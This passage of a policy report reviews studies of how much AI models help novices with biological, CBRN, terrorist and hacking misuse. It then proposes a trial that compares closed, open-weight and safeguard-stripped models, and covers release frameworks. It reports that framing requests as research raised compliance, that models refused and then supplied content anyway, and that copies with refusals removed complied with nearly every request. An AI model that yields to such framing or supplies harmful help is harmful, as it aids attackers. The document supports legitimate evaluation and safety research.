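The researchers preregistered completion of all three middle tasks as the main outcome. Five people in the internet group and four in the group with models completed all three. The table gives the results for everyone who started. The percentages for most individual tasks are derived from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

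| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| **All three middle tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **0.79 (0.24–2.62)** |

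None of these differences is statistically significant, but the last interval is very wide. The data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate to a quarter to models multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people succeeded in either group. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

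Several secondary results favour the models. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, against 62.5% of those without. Hong and colleagues call this significant (P = 0.025), but they tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, and *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a much stricter threshold, 0.005, for new causal claims. People with models also finished cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models got that far.

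After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, with an 86% probability that the effect is positive. The trial as a whole best supports a modest benefit, though no benefit remains plausible.

The chat records suggest why access to models didn't help more. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others but were no quicker to request the right ones. Four in ten of those with models never uploaded a photograph to one, and heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

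The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered the main outcome in advance and did not tell scorers which group they were scoring, which made it harder for anyone to steer the result.

### A study of biology questions

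Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, obtained a much more striking result. (The lead author is not the Zhang who wrote the taxonomy of attackers.) The team came from Oxford, Berkeley, SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI. It gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with models and without them. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, each worked either with models or without them.

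Models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval they attach to it, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

*Without models: 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053. With models: 0.17 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.205.*

The odds of a correct answer rose about fourfold and accuracy rose to about three and a half times its earlier level, which is still a large improvement. Participants with models scored higher on seven of the eight sets.

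The exception was a long virology problem, where people with models scored 53% and people without them 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. This fits the idea that models helped mostly by finding information, but only about 15 people did the problem, and its instructions left out a required part.

Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. On a virology problem-solving test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But some of the novices' advantage may come from extra time, since they had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30.

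Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one set of laboratory questions, the best model scored 60.5% and the assisted novices scored 42.2%. People who learn to use models well could therefore gain more than these participants did.

The study's most quoted figure on safeguards is also its weakest. Written comments from 89.6% of participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. That share includes everyone who never mentioned safeguards, including anyone who never received a refusal.

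### How both results can be true

Participants in the two studies used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models don't explain the difference. Chance probably doesn't explain all of it either, because a 3.5-fold increase lies outside the laboratory trial's interval for completing the core tasks.

The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different obstacles. A question tests whether someone can find or work out an answer in an hour or two, and models are very good at shortening that search. In the laboratory, people had eight weeks to search, watch videos and learn from failed attempts, so those without models had time to catch up. The work also required skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A model may make a hard question far easier to answer but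 add little to a project if the person would have found the answer anyway, or if something else was holding them back.

Results from a third study fit this explanation. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Amazon in which people with a little scientific education wrote attack plans on paper. One group used a model from the start, a second used only a search engine, and a third used a search engine and then revised its plans with a model's help. This design separates a model's help with writing a new plan from its help with improving an existing one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. In all four fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), they sometimes rated the instructions in plans written with a model as highly as an expert's.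 But the trial confirmed a material improvement over the search engine only in the radiological field, so good instructions from a model are evidently not enough to show that it adds anything.

In a threat model, the question study is evidence about the learning and planning steps, and the laboratory trial is evidence about the practical steps. Applying the fourfold figure to a whole biological attack would probably exaggerate the added risk, and applying the laboratory result to planning would understate it.

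### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

Automated tests can cover many more models than a trial can. Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit based in London, tested 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, with nearly 2,500 requests drawn from real terrorist uses of AI. Two of the open-weight models were copies that other people had altered to remove the safeguards. Each request stated an intention to cause harm, an intention to do research, or no particular intention.

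Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports these results:

- About a third of all answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.
- Models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15% they began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway.
- Presenting a harmful request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, with the technical content unchanged.
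- The two altered copies complied with 89% and 100% of requests.
- Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms.

Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, and two Mistral models and the copies altered to remove refusals ranked lowest. Tech Against Terrorism concludes that being open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. That is fair for models as their developers release them, but the results for the altered copies show that an open-weight model's good ranking means little once somebody has removed its refusals.

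The overall figures are easy to misread because most of the models were open-weight and each counted equally, regardless of capability. If all 27 models received the same number of requests, excluding the two altered copies would raise the refusal rate from 57% to about 61%. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) introduces the finding by saying that a third of chatbots were willing to help, but the figure was a third of answers.

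Each request was a single question in English, with no follow-up, jailbreak or second try after a refusal. Real users rephrase refused requests, and claiming to be a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose more than doubled compliance. The figures are therefore a lower bound on how often a persistent user could get these models to answer.

Real-world harm could be lower than these results suggest, because an answer that graders consider usable may contain mistakes, and the person may never act on it or may fail for other reasons. Tech Against Terrorism therefore goes too far when it infers from the simple design that the real-world risk must be higher. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher who spoke to DW, expects more attacks to involve AI but doubts that AI will make them more successful. Adam Hadley, Tech Against Terrorism's director, worries most about a model patiently coaching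 someone over a long conversation, which single questions can't test.

### Which releases the studies cover

| Study | Release condition tested | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Closed models with their safety filters switched off | The same models with filters on; open-weight models, original or altered |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly well-known closed models, which participants could combine as they liked | Separate results for each kind of release |
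| Gupta and colleagues | A model under controlled conditions before release | The product as customers later got it |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Four closed and 23 open-weight models, including two altered copies | Repeated attempts, altered copies of most of the open-weight models, and the effect of monitoring and bans |

None of these studies compares what people achieve with the same model under different kinds of release. The laboratory trial comes closest to an open-weight release in its lack of filters, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without them. But the trial's models kept their refusal training and were the best closed models of their time. The trial is therefore better evidence about how much an open-weight model of similar ability could help a novice than about the open-weight models available in 2025.

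### Harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks

Researchers can't responsibly ask novices to make a dangerous virus, so they need a harmless task that requires the same skills. Hong and colleagues used a virus and bacteria that don't cause disease, and human cells that had tested negative for human pathogens. They also split the work into separate tasks, so participants never carried out the whole process, though they had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production.

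The trial was realistic because participants had to find their own methods, choose materials, use unfamiliar equipment and recover from failure without a teacher. With a written procedure, it would mostly have tested whether people could follow instructions.

Each substitution leaves something out. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory, so their trial doesn't show whether a novice could set one up or obtain materials that suppliers restrict. They also simplified the DNA task. An assessor should list these omissions beside the steps in the threat model and ask specialists who did not design the task whether the remaining steps need the same skills as the dangerous version.

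Tests with harmless tasks also don't measure the effect of safeguards, because a model that would refuse to help with a dangerous virus can be expected to help with a harmless one. The results therefore apply to people using a model that never refuses, which suits an open-weight release. For a closed release, the assessor has to combine them with a separate test of how often attackers get past the refusals and filters.

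The same approach works for other kinds of misuse. For hacking, researchers can use practice networks with no connection to real companies. For fraud, they could have participants write fake notices from an invented bank and send them only to people who have agreed to receive test messages. Written attack plans are harder to make safe because a good plan is dangerous in itself, so researchers need to store and grade them under tight security.

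### What a null result means once models improve

A null result, meaning no statistically significant difference, does not prove that a model doesn't help. The laboratory trial's interval included success rates up to 2.6 times as high. An assessor who entered only "no change" in the formula for added risk would discard most of what the trial found. It is better to run the formula with the top of the interval as well and see whether the decision changes.

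That works only for models like the ones in the trial. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that performance in some areas doubles every eight months. At that rate, it would have roughly quadrupled between the end of the trial and December 2026. Nobody knows how much such an improvement would help a novice in a laboratory, so even 2.6 isn't a safe upper limit for a current model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A RAND trial of biological attack planning, cited by Gupta and colleagues, found no significant difference, but that result is even more out of date because the trial used models from the summer of 2023.

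A null result, like a capability test, can become outdated as tools improve. It can also become outdated as users get more skilled with models. This matters most for open-weight releases, because copies remain in use for years. A finding that a model helps stays valid longer, because later models are unlikely to be worse at the task.

Repeating a whole trial for every new model would be impractical, but an earlier trial can show which problems to test. In the laboratory trial, wrong DNA sequences and materials held people back. A developer could give a new model the same problems in an afternoon, and if the model solved them, the trial's null result would no longer be good evidence for that step. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* similarly recommends using large trials to build quicker tests. If scores on those tests improve sharply, the developer has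 a reason to pay for another trial. Until it has the results of that trial, it should treat the amount of help the new model gives as unknown.

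## Design an independent study that compares release types

An outside team could run the missing comparison, in which people use the same model under different kinds of release, by following seven steps:

1. Choose a documented scenario. Start from a real case of misuse and build a harmless version of the step where the type of release seems to matter most.
2. Fix the attacker profile by setting all six of Zhang's attributes before anyone tests a model. Zhang compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers file before a trial, which make it harder to adjust assumptions to suit the results.
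3. Register the hypotheses and thresholds publicly. Name one main outcome, the smallest difference that would matter, and what the team will conclude from each possible result.
4. Select the conditions, including the exact model versions, safeguards and tools that each group will have.
5. Run the test. Let chance decide who joins which group, and keep the group names from the people who score the results.
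6. Have the plan reviewed by an ethics committee before the study, and the findings by outside specialists before publication.
7. Report everything, including departures from the plan.

### Four groups and a practice network

The scenario could come from Anthropic's account of criminals who used one stolen credential to take over a company's cloud systems. The team builds a practice network for an invented company. Each participant starts with one employee's password and tries to reach a marked file on the backup server. Software records every completed step, so no one has to judge whether an attempt succeeded.

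Hacking suits this comparison better than biology because harmless biology tasks rarely trigger the safeguards that distinguish the releases. Requests for help with a practice network look much like requests for help with a real break-in. Participants are free to tell the model that the task is only an exercise, since real attackers do that too, and researchers can use the chat logs to measure how often this gets the model to help.

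The attacker in this example works alone, has ordinary computer skills and a vague idea of how break-ins happen, and has less than $1,000 and up to a week. Participants are therefore adults without security training, and each has 20 hours over five days.

| Group | What participants can use |
|---|---|
| Internet only | Ordinary websites, with AI tools blocked |
| Closed model as deployed | The product that customers get, with its filters, monitoring and bans running |
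| Open-weight model as released | The developer's original weights, with refusals intact and no outside filters |
| Research copy without safeguards | The same open-weight model with its refusals removed, on the team's secure machines |

The research copy stands in for the altered copies that other people are likely to publish after a release. All three groups with models should use the same chat window and agent software, because a better interface could otherwise cause a difference between the groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about this problem. A shared window also hides the model's name, which limits the effect of participants' expectations, although refusals and bans will give some of them a clue about which model they have.

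For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of this kind. Several worried about cheating. A bonus for reaching the file would make participants try as hard as a real attacker but also give them more reason to cheat. The interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, keeping the groups apart and offering an amnesty afterwards, so that anyone who broke the rules could admit it without losing money. Hong and colleagues lent participants laptops and used separate rooms in their laboratory trial, and only four of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI tools to study.

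While still planning an experiment, one interviewee noticed more refusals from what was supposedly the same hosted model. The team should ask the closed developer to keep the model version fixed, but should let it update its filters and bans as usual, because that ability is part of what makes a release closed. The report should give the date of every change. All groups should run over the same weeks, so that other events affect them equally.

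### Thresholds to register in advance

The main hypothesis in this example is that the research copy raises the share of people who reach the file from 5%, with the internet alone, to 15%. The team also has to decide what such a rise would mean, which is easier to do honestly before seeing the results. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold improvement among novices in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Such a conversion is guesswork, but registering it in advance lets readers see what the team assumed.

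After their trial had ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success, because the materials they had supplied made the original target unrealistic. They did so before learning who had been in which group, so they could not choose the threshold that favoured one side. A team that needs to change its plan should also do so before learning the group assignments, and should publish both versions.

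*Principles and Guidelines* calls for a single main outcome, chosen in advance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues against reducing a study to one yes-or-no result and favors measuring progress at several points along the task and observing how people use the model. A study can do both if reaching the file is the main outcome and the earlier steps are secondary ones. The earlier steps matter most when few people finish, because they can still show that one group got much further than the other.

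### How many people the study needs

Suppose the team accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and wants an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real rise from 5% to 15%. The standard formula gives:

*People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137*

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part reflects how much results would vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference the team hopes to detect. Each group therefore needs about 140 people, so four groups need about 560. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method that Hong and colleagues used because successes were rare, would raise this to about 160 per group.

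Four groups allow six pairwise comparisons. If the team makes three of them, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm could approach 15%. A simple remedy is to limit the risk for each comparison to a third of 5%, which requires larger groups.

| What the study has to detect | People per group | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5% against 15%, one main comparison | 140 | 560 |
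| 5% against 15%, three planned comparisons | 185 | 740 |
| 5% against 15%, at the 0.5% level that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims | 235 | 940 |
| 10% against 15%, one main comparison | 685 | 2,740 |

The last row is a serious problem for this kind of study because two groups that both have a capable model are likely to differ less from each other than from a group with no model. Halving the difference multiplies the number of people needed by almost five. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total, fewer than a single group needs here.

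The calculation also depends on guessing the success rates correctly. Hong and colleagues planned for much higher rates than they got, and the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed also guessed too high, expecting 12% without models and 27% with them. A pilot helps, but a small one can reveal only large errors in these guesses. If none of 30 participants reaches the file, the true success rate could still be almost 10%.

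In the laboratory trial, 25 of 153 people dropped out or missed too many sessions. At that rate, the team would have to recruit about 170 people per group to finish with 140. The main analysis should count those who leave as not having succeeded, as Hong and colleagues did, since people may drop out because their tools don't help.

### Separate the release from the model

If the closed and open-weight groups use different models, a better result with the closed one could mean that it is more capable, that its safeguards are weak, or both. The cleanest solution is to test one model both hosted and downloaded. Many developers of open-weight models also run them as a service, so the team can add a fifth group that uses the same open-weight model through an account, with filters, monitoring and bans.

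These invented results show what the fifth group adds:

| Group | Reached the file | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 7 of 140 | 5% |
| Closed model as deployed | 17 of 140 | 12% |
| Open-weight model as released | 13 of 140 | 9% |
| Research copy without safeguards | 21 of 140 | 15% |
| Same open-weight model, hosted with safeguards | 8 of 140 | 6% |

The last two rows concern the same underlying model, and the success rate is nine points higher without the safeguards (95% interval: 2 to 16 points). That difference is the best estimate of what publishing this model's weights would add for this attacker, compared with only hosting it. Looking only at the second and third rows could mislead a reader into thinking that closed release is more dangerous. The team can conclude very little from the research copy's three-point lead over the closed model, because the interval runs from −5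 to 11 points.

The fifth group's results depend on the service's safeguards. If the developer's service has no filters and never bans anyone, hosting will look no safer than downloading. The team could instead host the model itself, with published filters and its own rules for banning accounts. That would let it run the comparison without the developer's permission, but the result would describe the team's safeguards and not those of any real company.

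A closed developer could allow the same comparison by lending the team a version of its model without safeguards. The team could compare that version with the normal product to estimate how much the safeguards reduce an attacker's success, and so how much protection the public would lose if the weights leaked.

### Cost and cheaper first stages

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to one of its organisers in a post published by METR (2026). At the same cost per participant, about $12,400, a study of 560 people would cost roughly $7 million. It should cost much less than that, because most of the trial's costs were fixed and a practice network needs no laboratory. Paying 560 people $30 an hour for 20 hours each would cost $336,000. The organiser considers skilled staff scarcer than money, particularly people who can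 run the day-to-day operation.

It makes sense to spend the large sums only if cheaper tests justify them. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, recommend starting with simple tests and moving to harder ones if the results are unclear or worrying. In their example, a cheap first test of whether a model can find software flaws points it to the faulty section of code. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack. If it succeeds, a harder test is needed, because passing the first one shows little.

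For the practice network, the stages could be:

1. Let each model attempt the network alone, with agent software. This takes days and requires no participants. If even the research copy can't complete the early steps, a large trial is probably premature. If it finishes almost every time, the network is too easy, or the useful question has become whether a novice can set the agent running.
2. Run a pilot with about 30 people to find confusing instructions, ways to cheat and tasks that are far too hard. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggests using AI agents as extra pilot participants, though agents may not behave like people.
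3. Compare only two groups, the hosted model with safeguards and the research copy. This takes 280 people and addresses the question about release type directly.
4. Add the other groups if the answer would affect a decision.

The easiest group to leave out is the one using the open-weight model as released. Its participants face refusals that a real attacker could avoid by downloading an altered copy, and an automated test can measure those refusals for much less money.

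### Getting access

The team can test public weights in depth without asking the developer, but it can't learn from them how many people try to misuse the model or how often they succeed. An outside study meant to inform the decision to publish the weights must also start before they are public, so it needs early access and therefore the developer's consent, just as it would for a closed model.

The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between, but only for releases that a developer can reverse. An open-weight model therefore needs its trial before publication, or at least a trial of a similar predecessor.

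With a closed model, an outsider can buy an account and start testing, but a proper study needs more from the developer:

- consent to the study, in writing;
- a promise that testing won't cost the researchers their other accounts;
- logs showing which requests the filters stopped and when monitoring flagged each study account;
- for some questions, deeper access, such as a version without safeguards.

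If the developer exempts the study accounts from bans, participants no longer face the product that attackers face. Bans should apply as usual during the test, but the researchers should be protected from any further consequences. The developer's enforcement staff shouldn't know which accounts belong to the study, so one person elsewhere in the company can keep the list. When a participant loses an account, the team can replace it after as long as a real attacker would need to get another. The logs should cover only the study's accounts, to avoid exposing customers' conversations.

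The team should also settle its right to publish before it starts. A developer may reasonably ask to check for hazardous details and factual errors by a fixed date, but it should have no veto over the conclusions. This is a practical concern, since METR's review of the gpt-oss tests needed OpenAI's approval. Free accounts and special access count as support from the company, and the report should disclose them along with any money.

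### Legal protection for researchers

A team that can't get consent may have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards. Stanford HAI describes an assessment in which none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Some companies' terms restricted safety research, and researchers who reported flaws could have their accounts suspended. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that even an implied threat of a ban discourages people from looking for faults.

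The assessment comes from *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which proposes two voluntary commitments for companies, one legal and one technical. Under the legal commitment, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its published rules for reporting flaws. It also treats their research as authorised under the main US law against computer intrusion and waives any terms of use that forbid it. Under the technical commitment, the company tries not to penalise researchers' accounts, restores any that it suspends by mistake and offers an appeal. It reviews requests for research access independently and doesn't reject research for being against its interests.

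A version of this now exists. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for outsiders to report security flaws, published a standard "Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor" in January 2026 for other companies to adopt. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to extend to AI an earlier US Justice Department policy on good-faith security research. It applies only to companies that adopt it, and only to the products they list. It can't stop a third party from suing, and it doesn't oblige anyone to hand over logs or a version without safeguards.

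US copyright law poses a separate risk because it forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In 2024 the government refused to exempt research on AI trustworthiness. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* explains that the head of the Copyright Office thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from this law, and that legislators or another agency might be better placed to help. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy still considers the decision a partial win, because the Office clarified that the usual research techniques don't violate the law. That clarification reduces this legal risk, but companies can still close researchers' accounts.

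The exemptions come up for review every three years. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the latest review in June and issued proposed rules on October 28. Petitions for new exemptions were due by August 24, so a US team that needs one should check whether the proposed rules cover its work.

Researchers who use public weights avoid most of these problems, but they still have to read the model's licence. If they rent machines for the research copy, they should also get written permission from the hosting company, whose terms may forbid such a model.

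### Ethics review and secure handling

An ethics committee will consider what participants learn as well as how the study affects them, because several hundred people will practise breaking into a network, some with a model that doesn't refuse any requests. The team can reduce the danger by building the network around flaws that real companies fixed long ago, screening applicants and recording every session. Participants have to agree to the recording and understand that they will be using AI.

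*Principles and Guidelines* suggests the common courtesy of offering the comparison group access to the AI afterwards, so that it doesn't miss out. That is fine for a commercial product, but nobody should receive the research copy as a reward.

The research copy should stay on machines that connect only to the practice network and the supervised terminals. Participants can send it requests but can't copy the weights. The team should limit how many staff can access the files, log each access, and delete the copy after outside reviewers finish checking the results. The chat logs need similar protection, since they may contain working attack methods.

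Hong and colleagues provide a useful model for review. Besides an ethics committee, they had a board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. A study on the practice network would need a board that includes people who defend company networks against break-ins. Funders can advise the board, but they shouldn't be able to block unwelcome results.

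### Report the results and disclose the faults

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends wording results so that they are hard to exaggerate. The main result of the invented study would read: "Among adults without security training, access to the research copy raised the share who reached the file within 20 hours from 5% to 15%, compared with the internet alone (a rise of 10 points, 95% interval 3 to 17)." Applying the result to skilled criminals, another network or a newer model requires further evidence.

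The report should also state what the study could have missed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, explicitly calls for this. If two groups of 140 both succeeded 5% of the time, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +5 percentage points, so the study couldn't rule out a doubling of the success rate. Large effects also call for caution, because repeats of studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the original size. This is a good reason for a second team to repeat a surprising result before anyone relies on it.

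The team needs a separate plan for disclosing any faults it finds during the study. With a closed model, the researchers can tell the developer privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. With public weights, there is no such repair to wait for, so a delay is useful only if somebody can act during it. Hosting companies can add filters, download sites can remove files, defenders can fix the software that the model helped to attack, and the developer can correct its next model. The researchers should tell these groups first and set a publication date that doesn't depend on a patch.

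They can then publish the type of fault, how often it occurred and how much it helped, while withholding the prompts and the method. Naming a particularly dangerous altered copy would mostly draw attention to it. Paskov and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for different readers, so a government safety institute could receive the full report while the public gets a shorter one. But if attackers are already sharing a method, withholding it protects hardly anyone and leaves defenders less prepared.

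### Study derivatives in the field

A field study of download sites complements a trial because it shows which versions are available, while the trial shows what people can do with a version that the researchers chose. The team can base its research copy on the altered copies that people download most.

The researchers should register their search terms and search date, since earlier counts of modified models differed partly because the teams searched differently. They should then draw a random sample of the project pages they find, download the models onto isolated machines and test how often each one refuses requests and how capable it is. A sample of 200 would estimate the share that comply with harmful requests to within about seven percentage points. A second sample should give popular models a greater chance of selection, because downloads are concentrated in a few models. If the team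 repeats the search every week after a major release, it can also measure how soon altered copies appear, how much ability they lose and whether removing a file reduces downloads or only moves them elsewhere.

Such a study covers only what people share openly, because private copies don't appear in any search. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that decentralised use makes the spread and effects of open-weight models hard to track. An uploader may also name the wrong original model or call a model "uncensored" when it still refuses requests, so the researchers have to test the files as well as count them. A site's operator could supply better figures than raw download counts, such as the number of separate accounts that downloaded a file, but the researchers would then need a company's consent again.

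## Turn the assessment into a release decision

An assessment can show roughly how much a release would help attackers, but somebody still has to decide whether that is acceptable. The decision is hardest for public weights, because a mistake is permanent. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai gives the most detailed guidance. Tse and colleagues sort the evidence under four headings:

- Deployment environment: where people will run the model, for what purpose and with what oversight.
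- Threat source: who or what could trigger harm, including attackers, flaws in the model and human error.
- Enabling capability: what the model makes possible without added safeguards, especially any ability that a particular harm depends on.
- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better network security or checks on orders for DNA.

Environment, threat source and capability determine how much risk a release creates. Resilience determines how much risk society can absorb, and a release that creates more than that crosses the threshold.

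As discussed earlier, the capability threshold is lower for public weights. This follows from the first two headings, because the same capability is likely to cause more harm when the developer controls neither the setting nor who uses the model.

The framework's resilience heading doesn't settle whose resilience counts. Whether a model is acceptable can depend on the "receiving society", but downloaded weights reach every society at once. A large bank may be ready for better hacking tools when a rural hospital isn't. The cautious choice is to judge a release by the least prepared of the likely targets.

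### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework then places each model in one of three zones:

- Green: the developer may publish the weights. The remaining risk must be broadly acceptable for the model and for altered copies, including ones without refusals.
- Yellow: the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by hosting the model or approving each download. The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures.
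- Red: the developer suspends or postpones the release because the model has crossed a "red line", an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable.

The yellow zone is difficult for public weights because most of the measures that make a yellow model tolerable stop working once people download the weights. The safest reading is that a yellow model can be hosted or gated, but its weights should stay private until new evidence or better defences move it to green. Tse and colleagues are somewhat less strict. They list staged release as an option for yellow models, but don't specify what has to change before the final stage.

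They also recommend a "holistic judgment" rather than separate tests for each heading, and give no figure for how far to lower the threshold. Two careful developers could therefore put the same model in different zones. A developer can limit this freedom by writing down before testing how much added risk it would accept and which results would move the model to another zone.

Z.ai has an interest in the answer because it publishes models, and three of the framework's eight named contributors work there. The framework cites Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as a good example without naming the zone it belonged in. Still, few open-weight developers have accepted requirements this strict in writing.

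### What Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines promise

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, sorts models into three risk levels: critical, high, and moderate or lower. Meta usually tests a version without safeguards first, then estimates the risk that remains once it adds them. Each time, it asks whether the model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which leaves much to the judgment of the two executives who can approve a release.

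In the framework, Meta promises to publish a report on each frontier release, closed or open. Most usefully, it also promises to update the report if a closed model becomes an open one. These promises address an earlier failing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) noted that Meta had published the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own framework. The promise to update reports will matter soon. Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer in August, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Meta also announced plans to open Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

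The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a model rated High to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether a maliciously fine-tuned copy would reach High, concluded that it wouldn't, and published the weights. Applied consistently, this rule would keep the weights of a High model private, since its safeguards wouldn't survive malicious fine-tuning. But the framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards.

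Thinking Machines aims to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. For its Inkling models, the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and trained copies to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. It also considered whether image and audio input or easy customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use, which a comparison of top scores would not show. Thinking Machines says it hasn't decided what evidence should justify the next stage, what should halt progress, or how to measure society's readiness.

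All three companies decide for themselves whether they have met their own standards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, objects that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a shifting standard and without external oversight. METR reviewed the test method but had no say in the release. DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

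### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights because of the model's hacking ability. Axios reports that selected security partners got access in controlled settings. Z.ai also sold hosted access during the delay. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) dates the weights' release to the evening of August 28, while *GLM-5.3*, a review by the Italian company noze, gives August 25. The delay therefore lasted 11 to 14 days.

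ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai listed protections that include screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. As with any open-weight model, people who run their own copies can bypass these protections.

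*GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's model card, gives benchmark scores but no results from the safety review, so outsiders can't tell what Z.ai learned in those two weeks or what finding would have led it to keep the weights private. Two weeks is also short for an outside check, since CAISI didn't finish checking GLM-5.2 until 22 days after its release.

The model card also warns other developers that later training can increase a model's hacking ability more than expected. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, so all of its improvement came from later training. On one test of building working attacks, it solved 105 of 869 tasks, up from 29, and Z.ai admits that hacking ability grew faster than it expected. A team with similar resources could have tried similar training on GLM-5.2, so the delay protected people only from attackers who couldn't do that, who are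 nearly all attackers.

It also covered only the larger version. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, which is less than half the size, while the full model's weights were still private. By September 2, noze counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the full model. A staged release should cover every version of a model, because the smaller version is cheaper to run and may reach more people.

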